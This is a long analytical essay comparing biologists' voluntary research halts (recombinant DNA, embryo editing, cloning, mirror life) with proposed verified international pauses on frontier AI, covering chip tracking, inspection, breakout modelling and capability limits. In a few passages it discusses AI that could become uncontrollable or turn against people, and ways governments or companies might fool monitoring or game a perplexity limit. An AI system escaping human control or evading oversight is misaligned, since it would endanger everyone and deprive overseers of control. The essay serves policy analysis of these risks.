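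Zaidi and Dafoe contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Once a country can survive a surprise attack and still destroy its attacker, more nuclear weapons add little to its security. This made it easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to accept limits after decades of building up their arsenals. Nobody has identified a point beyond which advances in AI would add similarly little, so a country that is already ahead might still gain by going further.

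## Biologists who halted their own research

Governments made the decisions about nuclear and biological weapons, but the AI companies that talked about slowing down in September 2026 were proposing to restrain themselves. The closest precedents for that come from biologists, who have asked one another several times not to do certain experiments.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing *recombinant DNA*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, made such a molecule using a monkey virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if the molecule got into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain it was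 safe, so he held off putting the molecule into the bacterium.

Other researchers kept going, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* a working antibiotic-resistance gene. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and Berg chaired the committee that did so.

The committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee asked scientists to be careful in experiments with other animal DNA, but not to halt them.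 It admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and wanted an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do. Cohen and Boyer were among the eleven who signed.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says all of them observed the halt and calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* compares the appeal to the physicists' secrecy of 1939, but Leo Szilard had asked physicists to keep their results secret and did not ask them to stop their experiments. Nobody inspected laboratories in 1974 to confirm that everyone complied. The Soviet Union was then secretly setting up institutes to apply the same methods to weapons, and no foreigner could have checked their work.

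In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that the research should resume under strict rules. The halt had lasted seven months for most of the experiments.

In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main agency for medical research, issued its guidelines, which banned a few experiments and set containment levels for the rest. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to airlocks and showers. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria. At the middle level, they had to be weak enough that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Experience over the next few years suggested that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules in stages from 1979.

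Congress never turned the guidelines into law. The NIH could enforce them anyway because it funded the vast majority of the projects and could stop paying a laboratory that disobeyed. It had no such power over private companies, which could only promise to comply.

Critics have called the halt narrow, brief and self-interested, and each criticism has some merit. The halt covered two types of experiment. The organisers of the Asilomar meeting limited it to laboratory safety and left out weapons and the alteration of human genes, which worried many outsiders more. The people who decided when it was safe to resume also wanted to do the experiments. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech three months before the NIH issued its rules.

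Later experience suggests that the scientists judged the risk well and were, if anything, too careful. But they had little new evidence about the hazards when they restarted, because seven months was far too short to discover, for example, whether the new molecules caused cancer. They restarted because they had agreed on precautions, and they would have had the same reason to restart if the hazards had been real.

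The halt's limits probably also explain why everyone kept to it. Each laboratory gave up a few experiments for less than a year and could expect its rivals to resume at the same time. A request to stop all recombinant DNA research for ten years would have met much more resistance, especially once companies such as Genentech had investors.

### Gene-edited babies

CRISPR, a tool that biologists have developed since 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen place so that they can change it. Doctors use it to treat sickle cell disease. That treatment affects only the patient, but a change to an embryo can reach every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations may inherit it.

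In March 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, joined other scientists in urging colleagues not to try this in a pregnancy. UN News (2015) reported in October that a bioethics panel at UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, wanted a halt to such editing until the public had debated it. In December the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before the method was safe and there was broad agreement on using it, but neither they nor the earlier groups could make anyone comply.

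In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none had warned the public. A Chinese court convicted him of illegal medical practice in December 2019 and sentenced him to three years in prison. Since 2021 Chinese law has made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

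He Jiankui broke the scientists' norm within three years, but it did not collapse. Other scientists condemned him, and after a third edited child was born from the same project, nobody is known to have made another. In 2019 Berg and 17 others called for a fixed-term moratorium. Governments never agreed on one, but many countries had their own laws.

The American rule on edited embryos is flimsy because it expires unless Congress renews it each year. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), Congress has for about a decade added roughly 100 words to its annual spending bills to stop the drug regulator from considering trials with edited embryos, which effectively makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and technology at Arizona State University, thinks the measure has "held a line" and given people time for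 discussion. But companies that want it gone only have to get Congress to leave it out once.

Several companies now want to edit embryos. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that her new firm, Manhattan Project, would work "in the light, with transparency". It shut down in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. In September 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that Origin hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. A third company, Preventive, has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Max Berry, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Nucleostream, told a meeting in California that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Stein (2025) reported that He Jiankui, now out of prison,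 had gone from repentant to defiant and vowed to resume his work.

Many scientists still want to wait. Three professional societies proposed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (June 2026), Knoepfler called for a temporary moratorium after researchers at Columbia University reported progress with *base editing*, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have used the method on embryos in the laboratory, but the university notes that British law does not permit its use in patients.

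Each technical advance weakens the case for waiting, because scientists have justified the delay mainly by saying that editing isn't safe yet. The most persistent problem is that an edit may work in some of an embryo's cells and fail in others, while a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If a tenth of the cells were faulty and the clinic tested five, it would have a 59% chance of finding no faulty cells. If a company solved this problem, scientists would lose much of their stated reason for the ban and would have to rely on objections about inequality or about making choices for future generations. People agree much less about those objections.

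Patients have also lost little by waiting so far. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that editing could help with fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, because few couples are certain to pass a disease to every embryo. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common. Berry argues that the real purpose of editing is enhancement, such as having a more intelligent child. Experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence much, because intelligence depends on a great many genes. If it could, far more parents would want editing.

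### Cloned babies

Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby, although scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, the only lamb born from 277 attempts. In 2018 a Chinese team reported two healthy cloned monkeys after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. At success rates like these, anyone who tried to clone a person would probably cause many miscarriages, and perhaps the deaths of several infants, before producing a healthy child.

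Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning, but the United States has no national law that specifically forbids it, so law can't be the whole explanation for the absence of human clones. There is also very little demand, because cloning cures no disease and almost everyone who wants a child can have one another way. Barnett and colleagues, who think decisive technologies are inevitable, attribute the absence of clones to the decades a clone would take to bring any advantage. Investors have funded gene editing, which more parents might want, and this contrast supports their view. AI Impacts lists the genetic engineering of humans as a plausible case of people resisting a temptation, but has not investigated it.

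### Mirror life

In every known organism, DNA is built from "right-handed" parts and proteins from "left-handed" ones. Chemists can make mirror images of some of these molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A *mirror bacterium* would consist entirely of such mirror-image molecules. Evolution can't produce one because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

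Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned in *Science* that nobody should. Their argument goes roughly like this:

- Bacteria often slip into the body through tiny breaks in the skin or gut. The immune system normally kills them, but it recognises them partly by the shape of their molecules, so it might miss mirror ones.
- The viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it.
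- It would not necessarily starve. Some nutrients have no handedness, and *E. coli* can already live on them.
- Scientists could make it depend on a substance found only in laboratories, but once it existed, somebody else could fairly easily remove that safeguard.

The worst outcome would be a bacterium that spread through many ecosystems and killed a large share of plant and animal species, including people. No antibiotic could reverse this, because nobody could treat all the world's forests and soil.

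Most of the 38 authors had been sceptical at first, and some, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. The group thought nobody would be able to build them for at least a decade. They recommended that funders refuse to support attempts to create mirror life and that nobody make a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, but they wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue.

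In February 2025, two months after the warning, scientists met again at Asilomar. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the warning's authors wrote in Think Global Health that spring that they knew of no scientist who still aimed to create it. According to ECOticias, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium.

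International bodies have mostly offered advice. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) described a "window of opportunity" to act before the risks become real. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommended that countries consider a global forum to set red lines. A ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the kinds of mirror DNA that companies may sell were still only ideas in July, according to BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, so it is partly deliberate that advice has come before binding rules.

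The scientists disagree about where to stop. A cell makes its proteins with a *ribosome*, which consists of more than 50 proteins and several strands of RNA. A mirror ribosome could make mirror drugs easier to produce, but it would also supply one of the hardest parts of a mirror bacterium to make. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the warning who runs a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the line should be well short of the final step, because otherwise even a small breach would be dangerous. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) records that the adviser Gérard Escher argued at a meeting in Geneva for narrow, clear limits over sweeping rules that try to anticipate every danger.

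Some scientists doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Researchers can test these claims without building anything that reproduces, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, offers grants for such tests. Others are working on detection, and Nield reported in November that it may now be possible (*Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, 2026). If Perrin turned out to be right, the signatories' condition for lifting the halt might be met.

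### Whether a long warning helped

Scientists seem to have given up mirror life with very little fuss, at least ten years before anyone could have created it. This doesn't show that a long warning time makes restraint easy, because most of the warning time went unused. The first warning came in 1992, and the EU, the United States and China later funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019. Scientists discussed the risk informally for decades, but nobody studied it thoroughly until the technology began to look feasible.

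People have had even longer warning about AI. Turing and Good wrote about machines that would surpass people in the 1950s and 1960s, long before anyone could make money from one, but no restraint followed. People had also discussed altering human embryos for decades before CRISPR. An early warning doesn't make people act, but it helps if they act on it before there are companies, careers and customers to protect.

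Mirror life was also easy to give up because chemists can make mirror drugs without it, so hardly anyone loses by stopping. Scientists can't build it yet, so they haven't had to resist doing so. The commitment will face its first real test when the technology is ready, which the scientists who issued the warning expect to take 10 to 30 years.

| | How near the ability was | Money at stake | Who could do it | Harm one defector could do |
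|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Already possible | Little at the time, a great deal within a few years | A small but growing number of laboratories, mostly with public funding | Unknown then, and small as it turned out |
| Gene-edited babies | Possible by 2018 | Little for rare diseases, perhaps much more for enhancement | Many laboratories working with fertility clinics | Serious for the children and their descendants |
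| Cloned babies | Probably possible, with many failures | Very little | A few specialised laboratories | Serious for the mothers and children |
| Mirror bacteria | At least a decade away | Very little | Nobody yet | Possibly worldwide and irreversible |
| More powerful AI, 2026 | New models every few months | Enormous | A handful of companies | Possibly worldwide and irreversible |

How close a technology is to working doesn't predict very well whether researchers will hold back. Biologists halted recombinant DNA experiments that they already knew how to do. The number of laboratories matters more over time, because each extra laboratory makes it more likely that somebody will break a ban. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which the more people can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge the risks and go ahead. He Jiankui, however, knew that other scientists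 would object when he broke the norm against creating gene-edited babies.

A ban on gene-edited babies can survive a few such breaches. China punished He, the scientists kept their norm, and the children he had edited posed no danger to anyone else. Because a ban on mirror bacteria might not survive even one breach, Adamala and colleagues want to control the ingredients as well as the finished organism, so that anyone who tried to make it would have to get past several difficult and expensive steps.

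Only a few companies can build the leading AI systems, which is the most encouraging part of the comparison. Most of the rest is discouraging. The biologists who stopped in 1974 gave up little income, and the NIH could cut off funding to those who broke its rules. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who mostly want better models sooner.

The 1974 letter is still a useful model for a first step. Berg and his colleagues named the experiments to avoid and asked for a meeting within months to decide what came next. AI companies could defer a particular kind of training on similar terms, which rivals could accept more easily than an open-ended halt. The companies would also need to avoid the main weakness of Asilomar, where the people who wanted to resume decided when it was safe. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would help, but they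 could only report what they found, and the companies would still decide when to start again.

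## Whether a halt to AI could be checked, and how long it would hold

A treaty between governments could stop companies from deciding for themselves whether to restart. Two groups have worked out in detail how one might operate. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty for a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that could last decades (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", a year-by-year story in which the same two countries slow AI down, pause it for about five years and then let it continue.

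Both plans rely on the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. These chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories, so inspectors can count them.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would first limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model:

| Arithmetic operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
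| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

This would stop nearly all work on leading models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the most capable in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using the models they already have, but they couldn't train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

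Governments would then have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and open it to inspection. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Someone with an uninspected cluster of that size could reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

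During a halt, large data centres could stay where they are and keep the same owners. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. To find small sites, governments would have to rely on sales records, police work and whistleblowers.

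New chips are easier to follow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. The two governments could also limit how many chips the factories make each year.

Inspectors would still have to find out whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. With present methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange data much faster than chips that run an existing one, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent training but still let them run existing models. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't be sure, the owners would have to switch the chips off while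 inspectors watched.

Better methods can make up for fewer chips, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or reduces the compute it needs, and research into better AI chips. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Inspectors could interview these researchers and track where they work, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

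The draft treaty is weakest when one country suspects another of breaking it. A surprise inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of its biological weapons. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country run its own intelligence effort, with full access to what the inspectors find. A country that refused an inspection would also look guilty. But the accuser would still have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and doing nothing, without having seen the site.

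The halt would last until researchers had spent years solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI do what its developers intend, and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement might collapse before then.

### Plan A

Plan A also starts by finding the chips, but it lets companies keep improving AI. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, the two governments reach a deal in 2029 and send nearly all AI chips to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies train models there up to a capability limit that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts. They keep these systems in secure buildings and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe, which takes until about 2040.

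The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the rest would have one secret chip for every 66 it declared, and the project calculates that the country would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre.

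| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Only small ones, with a few exceptions | Allowed up to a rising limit, then a pause in the mid-2030s |
| Research on better methods | Banned if it advances general AI | Published for everyone to see, while governments try to slow it |
| New chips | Made under inspection, perhaps in limited numbers | Made in growing numbers, but new data centres are destroyed if the deal fails |
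| End of the halt | When experts agree that superintelligence can be safe, perhaps after decades | About 2040, or later if alignment is still unsolved |

Alexander gives three reasons for not stopping for longer: agreements between rivals tend to break down, a hidden project gets closer to success every year, and better technology will eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware. These are good reasons to use a pause well, but they would still apply in 2040 if nobody had solved alignment. Under the plan, the pause would then continue even though the plan's own supporters expect conditions to get steadily worse.

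The two plans disagree most sharply about research. In the online discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that if researchers keep publishing, somebody will find a method so efficient that controlling large data centres no longer matters. A member of the project replied that banning such communication would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another commenter pointed out a problem with secrecy. If only American and Chinese officials knew of an extremely efficient method, their governments, the two parties most able to break the deal, could each use it without the other finding out.

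### How governments could lose the option

Neither plan will work if governments start too late. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) describes 15 developments that could make AI much harder to restrain. He helped write the draft treaty and is a different person from the Barnett of Mechanize, who thinks full automation is inevitable.

| How hard it would be to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
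| Almost impossible | Better methods keep reducing the compute AI needs; a new kind of AI needs far fewer chips or becomes dangerous just by running for longer; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, releases one, or releases one that can spread by itself |
| Difficult | Existing chips become too scattered to find; many more factories learn to make them; developers learn to train models across small, separate clusters; bans on research fail; people come to depend on AI; world politics becomes more divided |
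| Reversible | Owners learn to fool the monitoring equipment; AI companies gain political influence; countries refuse inspection; nobody is willing to enforce the rules |

A dangerous model would be almost impossible to take back because it would be much easier to run than to train. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the model takes only a few. The largest freely available models are about a terabyte, small enough for an ordinary portable drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a government deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival. The warning time for a verified halt may therefore end when someone finishes training the model, even if nobody releases it.

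Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, the same ability would need 243 times less compute after five years (3⁵), while at the highest it would need 60 times less after one year.

Suppose a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today is dangerous. The table shows how long better methods would take to bring that model within the draft treaty's limits. The middle row uses the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025.

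| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time until the model needs only 10²⁴ operations | Time until it needs only 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

If training the model took 10²⁴ operations, a developer could do it without breaking the treaty's upper limit, but would still need inspectors' approval. If it took 10²², anyone with 16 uninspected chips could do it in about a week. The highest rate probably couldn't last, since five years of it would reduce the compute needed by a factor of nearly 800 million. But even at the lowest rate, a halt that limited only compute would fail within a decade. Barnett therefore thinks governments would need some limits on research for a halt to last more than a few months.

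Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed to about a seventh. That was roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. Another such discovery during a halt would give inspectors little time to lower the limits.

Barnett doubts that anyone will recognise the last chance to act, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone has trained it. He therefore recommends inexpensive preparations now, such as recording where chips go and requiring companies to report their most capable systems. These measures would not stop anyone from developing AI, but they would help governments respond faster if they later decided on a halt.

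### How growing compute weakens a pause

Even a pause that everyone obeys may become less stable as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models two countries that have stopped improving AI but keep building data centres. One leads the other by six months. If the follower secretly starts again, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up.

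The follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, and it copies what the leader already knows. Copying is fast when the follower is far behind but slows down as it runs out of things to copy. In a simple version of the model, the time to catch up with a leader that has stopped is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is how much faster copying is than the follower's own research at the start. If *δ* is 0.132 and *u* is 3.9, catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lead.

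Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. After a one-year pause, the follower's own research would be twice as fast, which halves *u* to 1.95 and cuts *T* to about 8.2 months. After two years, *T* falls to about 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which the follower also speeds up while catching up, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. After a two-year pause, the leader would have less than half as long to respond, even though the follower would be no closer than when the pause began.

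Gan then asks whether both countries would still want the agreement. Their choice resembles the prisoner's dilemma between rivals in a race. A country scores 2.5 if both obey and 1.0 if both race. If it cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time, it scores 3.2. If its rival catches it in time, the race resumes and it scores 1.0. When the chance of catching a cheat in time is 32%, cheating also scores 2.5 on average:

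0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

Cheating becomes unattractive if the chance of catching it is above 32%. But as the time to respond gets shorter, inspectors have to look harder to keep the chance at 32%, which makes monitoring more expensive. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is all it gains by not racing.

| Month of the pause | Time to answer a breakout | Each country's score after paying for monitoring |
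|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the score falls below the 1.0 that each country would get from racing, so they would no longer pay for the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold until month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month pause would be so close to its end that the leader would restart before a cheating country could catch up, so this version of the game would no longer apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree.

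These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the scores and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The growth of compute and the cost of monitoring affect the result most. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. Delay also affects the result, and cooperation would end at month 14.8 if the leader needed one month to restart after discovering a breakout. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original cost of monitoring.

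In the model, being overtaken at all also counts as a serious defeat. Yet in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still reach the final level of ability first, because it does research much faster than the follower. If all that mattered were reaching that level first, the follower would gain no decisive advantage by cheating.

In Gan's model, the follower secretly restarts its whole normal programme, which would be difficult if inspectors were watching nearly all its chips. If it could use only a hidden 1.5% of them, its own research would run at about 12% of the usual speed (the square root of 0.015). In the simple version of the model, with copying unchanged, catching up at the start of the pause would then take about 26 months instead of 12. Good chip tracking could therefore delay the follower considerably.

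More worryingly, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in the model leaves a 68% chance that the cheat succeeds. The risk of being caught may be enough to discourage a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but it would not be very reassuring if the secret project could produce an uncontrollable superintelligence. Reducing the cheat's chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would pay for, though countries that were more afraid of a race would pay more.

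### Objections to a halt

Kokotajlo worries about the same growth in compute. If a deal fails after several years, companies might have 10 or 100 times as many chips as when it began, and an intelligence explosion would go correspondingly faster. At Gan's assumed rate, compute would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year pause. Plan A's remedy is to destroy the data centres built since the deal, so that everyone returns to roughly where they started. This would be very hard, because those data centres would by then be running much of the economy, and a government preparing to cheat would try to protect its own. The draft treaty's limit on chip production looks more dependable, since it prevents the chips from accumulating, but it would also leave less compute for the useful AI that both plans are meant to preserve.

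Others fear that a halt would hand the lead to an authoritarian rival. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, which could use powerful AI for repression. Plan A would give up much of that lead by publishing research and letting other countries catch up. Better inspection can't settle a dispute over whether the United States keeps its lead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington is least likely to accept the concessions that most attract China, while China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

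Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty. They think this is worthwhile because an uncontrollable superintelligence would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else. Kokotajlo makes the same point by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons, which hardly ever threaten their owners. The argument is sound if the danger is as great as they believe. An American official who thought the risk of losing control was 1%, and the risk from Chinese dominance much higher, would have good reason to reject it.

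Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Since Chinese companies build largely on American progress, slowing the United States would also slow China. Gan's model supports this at first. A leader that stops keeps its six-month lead for a year, but after that the follower overtakes it. Some domestic rules increase the danger in the model. A limit on monthly risk slows the leader most in the last and most dangerous stage, which lets a less careful follower catch up. If the follower is racing, the limit raises the chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 97%.

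A halt would also give governments a great deal of power to track chips, question researchers and punish some kinds of scientific work, and two countries would make rules for everyone else. Scher and colleagues reply that if companies carry on as they are, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be worse. That may be true, but the treaty would still need limits on what inspectors may look for, and courts that can overrule them. Plan A spreads power more widely by having each country regulate its own companies and making research public. But *AI 2040*: Is it Actually a Deal?, a critical essay, argues that even when everyone can see what everyone else is doing, the countries with the most bargaining power would decide what to forbid.

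Finally, people would have to wait longer for the benefits of more capable AI. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and Plan A allows AI to do most paid work and help cure diseases during the pause. He expects that over the next 20 years, today's AI would change the world about as much as the internet did, even with no further improvement. The draft treaty would permit that change, but people would go without whatever more capable systems could do. On Carlsmith's assumption that safe superintelligence would prevent most deaths, the average person would have about a 7% chance of dying during a ten-year delay.

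Whether that is too much depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions, and puts the chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A at about 15%. If both estimates are right, the plan reduces the risk by at least 35 percentage points, which easily justifies a ten-year delay. For someone who puts the present risk at 5% and cares mainly about people alive today, even a perfect plan would not be worth a ten-year wait, though a shorter pause might be.

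### Talks between governments

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about a halt. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that, after a summit that month, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in November that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

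A channel for incidents could help a government learn sooner that something has gone wrong. But neither country has agreed to declare its chips or admit inspectors, and every later step of both plans depends on that. In terms of Amodei's three steps, the governments are still discussing the easiest kind of global agreement. In July, before the companies' leaders called for slower progress, Plan A put the chance of it or something like it happening at 5 to 20%. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, a co-author of Plan A, who wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

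### What a limit should measure

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity* as the measure.

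Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing at random among four words. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. The measure is attractive because it tends to fall smoothly as developers add compute, and an inspector could calculate it for any model using a secret set of texts.

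Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later. He published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily manipulate it. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use more reinforcement learning instead, which might make the model much better at research or hacking without changing its perplexity.

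Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and afterwards it may be too late. Inspectors can apply a compute limit before training, unlike a limit on perplexity, but it permits more capable models every year as methods improve. A compute limit combined with a wide range of secret tests during training would be harder to evade than either measure alone. The tests would have to include long tasks as well as text prediction, and inspectors would need the power to stop training partway through.

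### Evidence that a halt could work

Governments could find out whether the inspections work before they sign an agreement. Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check on AI development, ranging from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers. If the six were fully independent and each had a 30% chance of catching a particular violation, there would be an 88% chance that at least one caught it. But much of the technology still has to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

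A good test of whether a halt could be checked would have one team try to hide banned training runs among the ordinary work of a working data centre, while inspectors from another country tried to find them. If the inspectors found nine out of ten within a few weeks, without learning the owner's commercial secrets, a halt would look much more practical. If a skilled team could usually deceive them, governments would have to rely on switching chips off.

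There is little time to develop more refined ways to check a halt. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for secure controls inside the chips. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027. A halt that began before then would probably have to rely on inspectors standing beside disconnected machines, which is crude and expensive but requires no new invention.

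The United States and China could also test whether they can find each other's chips. Each would declare its large data centres, and the other would compare the list with its own intelligence and chip factories' sales records. A gap of 1 or 2% would support the AI Futures Project's estimate. A gap of 10% would mean a secret project could have several times more compute than Plan A allows for. The two governments could then rehearse their response to a violation, because in Gan's example each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months.

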